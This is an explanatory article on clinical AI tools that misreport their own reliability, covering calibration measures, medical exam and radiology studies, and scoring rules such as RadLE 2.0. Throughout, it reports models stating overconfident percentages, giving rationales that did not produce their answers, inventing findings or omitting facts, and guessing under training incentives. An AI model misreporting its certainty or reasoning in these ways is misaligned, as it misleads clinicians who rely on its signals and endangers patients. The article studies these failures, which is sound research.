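# Clinical AI systems that misreport their own uncertainty or errors

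## What it means for a medical tool to misreport itself

Clinical AI systems are programs that help health professionals, and increasingly patients, to read medical images, answer clinical questions and write or summarise records. Their output usually gives some indication of how reliable it is, which may be a percentage, a written explanation, a warning, or just the look of a finished report with no warning. A system misreports itself when that indication does not match the facts. The term does not imply intent.

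A diagnostic tool misreports itself when it gives false information about its own reliability, which is different from making a mistake about the patient. Suppose an image-reading program misses a wrist fracture and labels its reading "95% confident". The reading is wrong, but the label is a separate claim that may still be true, since a program that is right 95 times in 100 is still wrong five times. The label is false if readings that carry it turn out right only 75 times in 100. Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, distinguish "being right" from "knowing you are right".

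A medical tool's report of its own confidence matters because doctors act on it. Nobody who signs off dozens of scans or notes in a day can redo the work behind each one, and the tool's own signals are the easiest guide to which ones to check. Doctors look again at a case with a low score or a hedge and let a high-scoring one through. A correctly flagged error takes a few minutes of a doctor's time, but the same error reported with high confidence is more likely to reach the patient because the doctor is less likely to check it. Boie and colleagues hypothesize, with only indirect support, that a model with reliable uncertainty flags may even serve clinicians better than a more accurate model that makes its errors with high confidence.

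### Three forms of misreport

Overstated confidence is the simplest form. The tool expresses more certainty than its accuracy supports, either in numbers or in words such as "definitely". A doctor can seldom detect this from a single case. Detecting it requires a record of many answers checked against the truth, and a hospital may not have one.

A tool can also supply a rationale that did not produce the answer. For example, a model might receive a chest X-ray with a referral note mentioning suspected pneumonia, then output "pneumonia" and a paragraph about shadowing in the right lower lung. If deleting the mention of pneumonia from the note reverses the answer while the image stays the same, the note determined the answer and the paragraph misstates the source of the diagnosis. The diagnosis may still be correct. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual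 Language Models* (2026) takes its terms for this from Jacovi and Goldberg, who in 2020 distinguished plausible explanations, which satisfy a human reader, from faithful ones, which reflect the process that led to the answer.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, define faithfulness more strictly. A faithful explanation identifies every causally important factor and correctly describes how they combined. Each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer, and the conclusion must depend on the stated steps rather than on something unmentioned. They also ask that the reasoning be sound, though less strictly, because a rationale can accurately record a model's bad reasoning.

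Not everyone agrees that a rationale must be complete. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that any explanation in words compresses what happened, so a rationale that omits an influence may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Barez and colleagues concede part of this and do not require a rationale to mirror every internal computation. For a clinician, omitting a minor influence does little harm, but omitting the one that settled the diagnosis defeats the purpose of reading the rationale. Researchers often take rationales at face value. In a sample of 1,000 papers on chain-of-thought, the written reasoning steps that a model generates before its answer, Barez and colleagues found 35 on medical AI, and 14 of those made central claims that relied on the steps as an explanation of the model.

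In the remaining form, the tool presents an error or a gap as a normal result. For example, a drafted note records a heart examination that nobody performed, a summary of a patient's chart leaves out a penicillin allergy, or a model describes the findings on an image it never received. The format of these outputs misleads even without a number or an explanation, because a complete-looking document implies that its contents came from the patient and that nothing important is missing.

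The invented material is usually called hallucination, meaning output that states as fact something the input or the medical evidence does not support. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a scoping review of 21 sources, found that they defined the term differently, which was one of several reasons its reviewers did not pool the results. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) would reserve the word for confident errors, meaning false information given without appropriate qualification. They regard a suitably hedged error as a hypothesis for the reader to check. Their definition is close to the idea of a misreport, but it does not cover the missing allergy, where the tool has stated nothing false.

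### The tools and the signals they give

Image classifiers take a scan or photograph and output a score for each finding they can detect, such as 0.83 for a fracture. The software then raises an alert if the score passes a cut-off. These tools don't write a rationale, but their scores can mislead, including when a tool returns an ordinary-looking score for an image it cannot handle.

Most of the newer products run on language models, which produce text and so can go wrong in more ways. Vision-language models also accept images and can write radiology reports. Chat assistants answer typed questions from doctors or patients. AI scribes record consultations and draft the clinical notes, while summarisers condense patient charts that may run to hundreds of pages. A doctor using a scribe or summariser typically sees only the finished text, with no confidence figure.

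There are two ways to get a confidence figure from a language model. The first uses the probability the model computes for each possible next token, a word or fragment of a word, as it generates text. For multiple-choice questions, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025), in *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, used the probability of the letter the model chose. Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. The second way is to ask the model how sure it is. Its reply, such as "90", is its stated confidence.

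A language model's stated confidence is generated text, like its answer, and does not necessarily measure the chance of being right. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) collected answers and stated confidence from eight models on general knowledge and reasoning questions. Each model then chose, in a separate step, whether to give its answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was correct. A "90" may therefore mainly indicate that the model will stand by its answer, while a doctor would take it as the chance that the answer is correct.

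### Measuring confidence

Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 80% of the days with an 80% forecast, and the same test applies to a model's answers. Researchers often measure miscalibration with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort answers into bands by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers.

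A model that answers 100 questions with 90% confidence in each and gets 70 right has a calibration error of 20 percentage points. The Brier score measures the same failure answer by answer. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. Each right answer here contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81, which gives a score of (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.25. If the model had given the same answers with 70% confidence in each, the score would have improved to (70 × 0.09 + 30 × 0.49) / 100 = 0.21, even though it would have made the same 30 errors.

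A doctor would gain little from the improvement, because 70% confidence on every answer does nothing to distinguish the 30 wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated but no help in finding an error, because it lacks discrimination, the capacity of a confidence signal to separate right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure of discrimination is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than a coin flip, and 1 is perfect separation.

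The model could instead give the same 100 answers with varying confidence. Suppose it assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, 45 of which are right, and 50% confidence to the other 50, 25 of which are right. It is still perfectly calibrated, but its confidence now provides some information about which answers are more likely to be wrong.

| Confidence on 100 answers, 70 of them right | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
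|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 50 answers, 50% on the other 50 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |

The Brier score reflects both calibration and separation, while calibration error reflects only calibration. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared three confidence signals whose calibration errors, between 0.036 and 0.043, were statistically indistinguishable. One of the three did more than twice as well as stated confidence on the part of the Brier score that reflects separation. A supplier that quotes only a calibration figure has not shown that its tool can help a doctor choose which cases to check.

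Discrimination also determines how much a tool can gain from abstention, which means declining to answer or handing the case to a human. If the model with the spread of confidence abstains whenever its confidence is below 60%, it answers 50 questions and gets five wrong, so the error rate among its answers falls from 30% to 10%. It also withholds 25 right answers, over a third of those it had. The model that reports 70% on everything can't lower its error rate this way, because any cut-off lets through all its answers or none.

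At the levels of discrimination that researchers usually find, filtering out a model's errors also means discarding many of its correct answers. Yona and colleagues put typical AUROC values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71, and cutting its errors to 5% meant discarding 52% of its correct answers. At 0.85 the loss was still about 28%, and it became negligible only from 0.95 upwards. No single cut-off suits every use, as Boie and colleagues also note. The right balance between missed errors and specialists' time would be quite different for a service that screens for a rare cancer than for one that answers routine dosing questions.

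### Why language models overstate certainty

Part of the explanation is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that this stage creates pressure towards false statements even if the text contains no errors. They compare writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. For a model whose probabilities fit its training text, the error rate in writing is at least roughly twice the error rate in judging. Models learn spelling and grammar well because these follow patterns, but strangers' birthdays do not. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, and it will state the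 wrong dates as fluently as the right ones. The same presumably applies to a detail that appears in a single case report.

Developers use later training to remove such errors, but most of the tests by which they compare models reward guessing. A typical benchmark gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right is then worth 0.1 points on average and an admission of ignorance is worth zero, so guessing is always the better strategy. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found only one that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. If a wrong answer instead loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, which is positive only when p exceeds L / (1 + L). This threshold is 75% for a penalty of 3 points and 90% for a penalty of 9. When Kalai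 and colleagues wrote these two penalties into the questions for four leading models of late 2025, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by refusing every question. Many developers also train models on people's ratings of answers, which adds to the pressure to guess because raters often prefer confident, fluent replies to hedged ones, according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, an older example consistent with this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning, the stage that trains a model on rewards, and less so afterwards.

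Incentives have begun to shift away from guessing. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes training methods that reward a right answer, leave abstention neutral and penalise an error. Like a test with penalties, these methods make answering worthwhile only above a certain level of confidence, though this threshold works only as far as the model's internal uncertainty matches its real chance of being right. Some leaderboards now penalise errors as well. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall whose subjects include health, deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals. In December 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest accuracy on it, at 79%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Artificial Analysis calculates that rate by dividing wrong answers by all responses that were not correct,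 including refusals, rather than by all questions. A model that gets 40 questions in 100 right, declines 54 and gets six wrong therefore has a hallucination rate of 10%, although 13% of the answers it gave were false.

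## How sure language models say they are on clinical questions

Medical licensing exams are a convenient test of stated confidence because every question has a known answer. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 exam questions in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 rephrased each question twice without changing the clinical details, which brought the total to 1,965. Each model chose an answer and divided 100 points of confidence among the four options.

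The models averaged 76.1% confidence when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong, so the percentage alone would have been almost no help to a doctor deciding which answers to check. No model's averages differed by much more than six points. Qwen2-7B, a small model, was slightly more confident in its wrong answers than in its right ones.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
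|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.0% | 70.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 73.8% | 64.4% | 59.0% |
| GPT-4 | 66.0% | 84.5% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3-70B | 63.4% | 59.5% | 53.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.0% | 81.6% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2-7B | 46.0% | 74.4% | 76.4% |

Weaker models tended to state higher confidence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stated lower confidence than their accuracy justified, which is safer than overstating it. Their percentages were still a poor guide to errors, because they gave nearly the same ones for right and wrong answers.

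A model's stated confidence also depends on how researchers ask for it. GPT-4o averaged 63% confidence when it had 100 points to divide. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) asked it for a single confidence figure on 500 questions from MedMCQA, a bank of Indian medical entrance exam questions, and it averaged 91%. Its accuracy was only a little higher, at 78% compared with 74%. The two sets of questions differ, but the way researchers asked probably explains much of the increase in confidence.

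### Whether newer models do better

The models that Omar and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier. Boie and colleagues tested a later generation on 2,000 MedMCQA questions, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and found better calibration. The average calibration error was 6.0 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.3 for GPT-5, compared with 12.7 for the older GPT-4o. But Gemini 2.5, which had the second-highest accuracy at 90.4%, had an error of 9.4 points because it was overconfident. Averaged over all six models, the error ranged from 4.1 points on skin disease to 14.1 on social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for all of medicine can greatly understate the error in a particular specialty.

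Some of the improvement may come simply from higher accuracy, which brings a model closer to the high confidence it states anyway. Tahermazandarani and colleagues' results suggest that GPT-5's confidence has also become a better guide to which of its answers are wrong. It answered 83% of their questions correctly, with an average stated confidence of 81%. Wrong answers given with more than 80% confidence made up 3.4% of its answers, against 18% of GPT-4o's. Given each model's error rate, about one in five of GPT-5's errors were stated with high confidence, compared with more than four in five of GPT-4o's. Withholding answers given with 80% confidence or less would also hold back some of GPT-5's right answers, and these figures don't show how many.

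Small models that a hospital could run on its own computers did much worse. Mistral-7B got half the questions right and averaged 99% confidence.

### Token probability

A model can report much higher confidence in an answer than the probability it assigned to that answer. For example, it might assign a probability of 55% to option B and 40% to option D, answer "B", and then report 95% confidence when prompted. Unlike the 95%, the 55% token probability comes from the calculation that selected the answer.

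Bentegeac and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probability in nine models on 2,522 questions from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4o was the most accurate model. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100, and the models usually gave multiples of five. The study used AUROC to measure how well each signal separated right answers from wrong ones, with 0.5 being chance. Token probability did better in every model, scoring between 0.71 and 0.87, compared with 0.51 to 0.70 for stated confidence.

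The difference between stated confidence and token probability matters when someone uses one of them to decide which answers to check. With Llama 3.1-70B, the best cut-off on stated confidence let through 72% of the wrong answers, while the best cut-off on token probability let through fewer than 10%. But the token probability cut-off also held back about a third of the right answers, compared with a tenth for stated confidence.

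Bentegeac and colleagues attribute the better result to how the models distributed probability across the answer options. Models usually put nearly all of it on one option when they were right, but often divided it among several when they were wrong. They suggest that models stating their confidence may instead be imitating the round, high numbers people use to describe how sure they are.

However, token probabilities also overstate the chance that an answer is correct. The best cut-off for separating GPT-4o's correct answers from its wrong ones rounded to 100%, so even an answer with a token probability of 95% counted as doubtful. Above the cut-off, 98% of its answers were correct, compared with 66% below it. A hospital would therefore have to set its own cut-off using questions with known answers. It would also have to do this separately for each language, because the AUROC of the smallest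 model's token probability dropped to 0.56 on exam questions from mainland China.

The method also depends on the vendor. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because neither made token probabilities available to outside software at the time of the study in 2024. Tahermazandarani and colleagues could not get them from GPT-5 in 2026 either. Anyone can obtain these probabilities from an open model, whose files are free to download, but a clinic that buys a finished product can use them only if the vendor provides them.

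A model's confidence is harder to measure in free text than in a multiple-choice test, where a single token settles the answer. A written diagnosis consists of many tokens, most of which have little to do with whether it is correct. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (Ren, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that wrongly diagnosed "anticholinergic toxicity", a form of drug poisoning. The model split the term into five tokens and was very unsure about the first, "Ant". The remaining tokens then had high probabilities, which brought the average to a reassuring 0.75.

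### Asking the same question several times

Another approach is to ask a model the same question repeatedly, with some randomness in its output, and see whether the answers agree. Testoni and Calixto (2026) compared this with other methods in *Mind the Gap*, testing ten open models on 1,810 questions from eleven specialties. The models wrote out their answers in full and marked the option they had chosen. For repeated sampling, each model answered every question ten times, with the options in a different order each time. The researchers calculated the semantic entropy of the ten answers, which is zero when they all agree and rises the more they differ.

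Repeated sampling gave the best results overall. On questions from six common specialties, its AUROC was 0.84 with DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.86 with s1.1-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The AUROC for average token probability over the whole written answer was only 0.66 and 0.74. This does not contradict the findings of Bentegeac and colleagues, who measured the probability of a single letter. Token probability appears to be a good signal when a single token expresses the decision, but a poor one when the decision is spread through a paragraph.

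Repeated sampling requires only more answers from the model, so it works with closed models. However, it takes ten times as much computation, and the delay may be too long for some clinical uses. It is also harder to apply to free text than this experiment suggests. Testoni and Calixto could group answers by option letter, but in an open consultation a person or another program has to decide whether "heart attack" and "acute coronary syndrome" count as the same answer.

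The study also tested a way to predict errors from a single answer. It used a simple formula based on the number of words in the model's written reasoning, the number of questions the model posed to itself and the number of times it wrote "Wait". The AUROC was 0.79 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.77 for s1.1-32B. A user would need access to the written reasoning, and a set of questions with known answers to fit the formula.

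Agreement among a model's repeated answers to a question shows how strongly the model favours one answer, which can differ from how likely that answer is to be correct for the patient. Ren and colleagues describe a patient whose only symptom is fever. Flu, a cold and pneumonia are all possible, but a model that has seen flu far more often in its training text may answer "flu" every time, even though the evidence doesn't support that diagnosis.

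### When information is missing

A common objection to all these experiments is that they are weak evidence about clinical use. Unlike real patients, exam questions come with the relevant facts and a set of options that includes the right answer. Marc Succi, a physician at Harvard Medical School quoted in Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), points out that real care involves uncertainty and evolving information. Doctors also seldom ask a chat assistant to state its confidence as a percentage.

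The objection is right about the percentages themselves. GPT-4o's shift from 63% to 91% shows how much they can depend on the prompt, and Boie and colleagues accept that models from different vendors may simply use the scale differently. But models might still be overconfident outside an exam, and several groups have tested this by making the task less like an exam.

Tahermazandarani and colleagues first added warnings to the questions that the clinical details might be incomplete. Under the strongest warning, confidence fell only from 81% to 80% for GPT-5 and from 91% to 90% for GPT-4o. The warnings removed no information from the questions and accuracy stayed about the same, so a well-calibrated model had little reason to lower its confidence. This casts doubt on their view that the models failed to respond to uncertainty.

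The other test replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%, so the newer model was worse at abstaining. GPT-5's confidence gave more warning, falling to an average of 69%, while GPT-4o's stayed at 86%. GPT-5 chose a wrong option with more than 80% confidence on 19% of the questions, compared with 43% for GPT-4o.

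The wording of the replacement option may have made the models look worse than they are. The case description was still complete, so a doctor who recognised the disease would have wanted an option that read "none of these". *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) used such an option and told the models in advance that it might be the right choice. On 100 US exam questions, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash still chose a wrong answer 6% to 18% of the time. On 200 MedMCQA questions, the range was 25% to 41%, at most about half of GPT-5's 81%. The later models may be better at this, or the clearer instructions may have helped, but the two studies can't separate these explanations.

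Afrasyab then ran a test without the answer options or the percentages. He took 50 written health conversations, deleted the second half of the user's last message, and checked whether each model noticed the gap or gave a definitive answer. Four AI models graded the replies. Excluding each model's grades of its own replies, the share of overconfident replies was 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 21% for Grok 4.3, 30% for GPT-5.5 and 33% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5's rate was 14% by its own grades.

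Two independent clinicians were stricter than most of the AI graders. They reviewed a sample of 50 replies, and one accepted 52% as suitably cautious while the other accepted 70%. The AI graders accepted between 66% and 84%. A vendor that relies on an AI grader could report a lower rate of overconfidence than clinicians would.

The experiment was small, and its automatic deletions were crude. Many cut a word in half, and 14 of the 33 shortened messages used for the clinicians' sample could still be answered. But restricting the sample to clinical messages with a real gap did not improve the result. The stricter clinician accepted only 46% of the replies to those messages. Exam questions and prompted percentages can't explain overconfidence in ordinary conversation.

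Training and instructions can make models more cautious. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* (2025) tested whether models could recognise when a published case report left the diagnosis uncertain. Five commercial models averaged 52% accuracy, while ConfiDx, a smaller model trained for this task, scored 80% to 90%. Maximin Lange of King's College London and his colleagues developed BODHI, a framework that encourages models to hedge and ask for context. According to Managed Healthcare Executive, it raised the rate at which one model asked a suitable clarifying question from under 8% to 97%. The researchers have so far tested it only on written cases. A model that asks more questions also doesn't necessarily report its confidence more accurately.

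### Confidence during a consultation

In a consultation, the evidence arrives gradually, so a useful confidence figure should start low and rise as the diagnosis becomes clearer. Ren and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, using synthetic patient dialogues, real doctor-patient conversations and exam cases with the answer options removed. The models named a diagnosis at six stages, as the share of each patient's information they had seen rose from 1% to 100%. The researchers compared 27 ways of estimating confidence, 16 of which needed access to the model's internal workings.

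Accuracy rose steadily as information accumulated, and stated confidence rose with it. When the researchers simply asked for a percentage, its correlation with accuracy across the six stages was at least 0.87 for both models on all three kinds of data, and at least 0.98 for GPT-4.1. This result is much better than those of the exam studies, but it comes from an easier test, which compares averages at only six points. A model that overstated its confidence by 30 points at every stage could still have a perfect correlation.

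Stated confidence also separated right from wrong diagnoses better than token probability and repeated sampling did in the two sets of dialogues, but it did worse on the exam cases. With Llama 3.1, one measure of token uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.77 on the exam cases and 0.50, no better than chance, on the synthetic dialogues. These results give some support to the objection to exam questions, since the signal that works best on an exam may not work best in a consultation.

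Ren and colleagues argue that a model's confidence should depend on both whether it has enough information and whether its answer fits. Their method, MedConf, looks up the expected symptoms of the proposed disease and checks which ones the patient's account confirms, omits or contradicts. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, it assigns appendicitis a confidence of only 30 because several decisive signs are unknown. On the synthetic dialogues with Llama 3.1, its AUROC was 0.13 higher than the average of the 27 existing methods.

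A model whose stated confidence matches its accuracy on complete cases may be overconfident when it has to gather the facts itself. In *MedRoundsQA*, Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues (2026) turned 1,387 exam cases into simulated consultations and found that the accuracy of 15 models fell by roughly 13 to 39 percentage points. A model that was well calibrated on the written cases will be overconfident in the consultations unless its confidence falls by as much as its accuracy.

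Models also have trouble keeping several diagnoses open early in a case. Succi's group tested 21 models on 29 written cases, revealing each case in stages. Medical Economics reports that the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the information, but failed more than 80% of the time to produce a suitable differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. Newer models generally did better, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that ran the study. On the study's overall score, Grok 4 and GPT-5 tied for first at 78%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash came last at 64%.

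### Responding to new facts

Medical schools use script concordance tests to assess how well students revise a judgment. The student reads about a patient and a possible diagnosis, then learns a new fact and rates how much it changes the likelihood of that diagnosis. Sometimes the correct rating is no change. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* explains that answers are scored by how well they agree with a panel of experts, which allows for differences of opinion in real practice.

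McCoy and colleagues gave ten models 750 such questions in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* summarises the results. OpenAI's o3 scored highest at 67.8%, followed by GPT-4o at 63.9%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.1%. The reasoning models matched or beat medical students on several of the exams but fell short of senior residents and attending physicians (fully qualified specialists). These models too often rated a new fact as strong evidence for or against a diagnosis and failed to recognise when it should have made no difference.

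This is overconfidence even though the models weren't asked for a percentage, because the error is in how far they move their judgment. PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible under uncertainty. An earlier preprint of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, offers some support, because the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, the reverse of their usual order on medical tests. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest, so reasoning training can't be the whole explanation. The results predate GPT-5 and later models.

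Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, examined the same ability using the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients. At several points in each patient's stay, they asked a model to estimate the risk that the patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They gave it only the current data in one version and added its previous estimate in the other. For Qwen3-8B, the main model in the study, adding the previous estimate increased the error in 46% of cases and reduced it in 30%.

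To measure the earlier estimate's influence, the researchers changed only that number and kept the patient's data the same. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. New evidence of a marked worsening in the patient's breathing raised the estimate by 45 points, while evidence of a matching improvement lowered it by only 26. Unlike the models in the script concordance study, this model ignored irrelevant additions.

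All eight models that Zeng and Zhang tested made larger errors on average when they could see their earlier estimates. These were small open models, and the main one was barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the leading commercial systems. Any tool that reads its own previous assessments in a patient's chart could still have this problem, because an early mistake could influence later estimates even after the evidence has changed. Prompts that told the model to consider the evidence first did not solve the problem. A filter that accepted a revision only when the breathing measurements supported it made the remaining revisions more reliable but left fewer of them.

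## A radiology test that lets models say "I don't know"

The CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India built Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test in which models diagnose scans without answer options. The first of its two versions forbade models to express any doubt, but the second scores them on it.

The first version of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025) tested four radiologists, four trainees and five AI models on 50 X-ray, CT and MRI images. The cases were difficult, but each had a single diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. The radiologists averaged 83% and the trainees 45%, while the best model, GPT-5, scored 30%. The prompt asked for a diagnosis on one line and ruled out "uncertainty statements".

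That instruction hid information a doctor could have used. In a case of appendicitis, GPT-5's written reasoning went back and forth between two forms of intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into another, then moved to Crohn's disease before settling on intussusception of the small bowel. A follow-up paper, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari et al., 2025), calls this a "reluctant wrong decision", but the one-line answer showed no reluctance. Gemini 3 Pro got the appendicitis case right. On the exam, it scored 51% through its web interface and averaged 57% over three further runs, making it the first general-purpose model to beat the trainees.

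### How RadLE 2.0 scores an answer

In July 2026, CRASH Lab released RadLE 2.0, which tests 16 models on 200 cases and compares them with a panel of radiologists. Each model rates its confidence from 0 to 4 and may answer "I don't know". According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, a right answer given with high confidence earns full points, an equally confident wrong answer loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero. The maximum is ten points per case, or 2,000 in total. The radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758.

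A fully confident answer with probability p of being right therefore earns 10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10 points on average, so the model should answer only when p is above one half.

A cut-off of one half is low for medicine. A model whose answers each had a 60% chance of being right would gain points while getting four in ten of them wrong. The cut-off for the Spanish medical residency exam is even lower, at one quarter, because a wrong answer loses only a third of the points a right one earns. The option a model rates most likely out of four always has a probability of at least 25%, so a model relying on its own probabilities would never leave a question blank. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026) avoids this problem by applying the cut-off to how often the model was right at a similar level of confidence on seven other exams. A hospital could do the same with past cases.

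Whether RadLE 2.0 rewards fine calibration depends on the points it assigns to the middle of the confidence scale. The Decoder reports the points only for high confidence and for abstaining, and CRASH Lab has announced a full paper. If medium confidence halved both the gain and the loss, a model with a 70% chance of being right would average two points by reporting medium confidence and four by claiming certainty. Its best strategy would be to claim certainty whenever its chance of being right was better than even. This scoring would test only the decision to answer, and it would encourage models to overstate their confidence in the answers they give.

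A different rule could give the same points at full confidence and still reward honesty. Let q be the stated confidence, from 0 to 1, and let a right answer earn 10(2q − q²) points and a wrong one lose 10q². Claiming certainty still gains or loses ten points, but stating 70% gains 9.1 or loses 4.9. A model with a 70% chance of being right would average 4.9 points for stating 70% and 4 for claiming certainty. Statisticians call a rule proper when the honest probability earns the best average score. However, this rule would give models little reason to abstain, because even an answer with a 20% chance of being right gains 0.4 points on average if the model states 20%.

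### Why a different model leads each ranking

RadLE 2.0 has three rankings, and a different model leads each. Claude Fable 5 had the best confidence-weighted score. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to that of the radiologists. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 led the handover index, which combines the reliability of the answers a model gives on its own, the share of cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist.

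An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each of these models claims full confidence whenever it answers.

| Invented model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy on all 200 cases | Errors among answers given | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 80 | 0 | 60% | 40% | 400 |
| B | 105 | 35 | 60 | 52.5% | 25% | 700 |
| C | 72 | 8 | 120 | 36% | 10% | 640 |

Model A has the highest accuracy because that measure does not penalize wrong guesses. Model B gives up 15 right answers to avoid 45 wrong ones, which raises its score by 300 points. Model C is the most reliable when it answers, but it leaves 120 cases to a radiologist. Its rank on a handover index would therefore depend on how heavily the index weights the share of cases answered.

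The real results fit this pattern. Muse Spark 1.1's hallucination rate had recently fallen by nearly half, according to The Decoder, because Meta's model refuses more often when it might be wrong. CRASH Lab found that several other models would have scored much better if they had abstained more. The problem was most obvious in open models and models trained specifically for medicine, which attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with high confidence.

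Training a model on medical data doesn't guarantee that its stated confidence will be useful. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) compared MedGemma, a medical model, with Gemma 3, the general model it is based on, on microscope images of bowel tissue. Using MedGemma's stated confidence to choose which answers to accept worked no better than random choice on one set of images and only slightly better on another. A simple rule based only on the tissue type MedGemma named did better on both. Gemma 3's confidence was more informative, with an AUROC of 0.70. The study covers only one task and one pair of models, but it gives hospitals a reason to test a medical model's confidence before relying on it.

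The Decoder's conclusion that the models "still lack any sense of their own limits" is stronger than the rankings support. Claude Fable 5 outscored a more accurate model, so it must have chosen better than that model did when to answer and how confidently. It earned about three quarters of the radiologists' score, and the radiologists earned half the available points, so the cases were hard for them too. The ranking covers models from mid-2026 or earlier, and CRASH Lab plans to add newer ones.

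### Whether hard cases exaggerate the problem

Datta and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases for their original set, which they describe as "spectrum-biased", and a reader sees each image without the patient's history or blood tests. Most scans in an ordinary radiology department show common findings or nothing abnormal, and a model would probably make fewer confident errors on them.

People also become overconfident when images are hard. *80% confidence, only 37% success* (Gueta, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site ynet, describes a study by the University of Haifa, the Technion and the Rambam medical centre. On difficult X-rays, professionals' diagnostic accuracy fell to about 37%, but they remained about 80% confident. Some of the overconfidence on a test like RadLE may therefore come from the choice of difficult cases and have little to do with AI.

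This is a good reason not to use RadLE's error counts to estimate errors in routine work. But the radiologists faced the same 200 cases and scored higher than every model. Doctors also most need a warning when a case is hard.

Models are overconfident on easier questions too. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Park and colleagues (2026) tested general-purpose models of different sizes on visual question answering (VQA) with radiology images. Some of the questions were very basic, such as which organ a scan shows or whether it is an X-ray or a CT. The models were overconfident however the researchers prompted them. The evidence on easier questions is weaker for the leading commercial models, which could make far fewer confident errors on routine scans than on RadLE.

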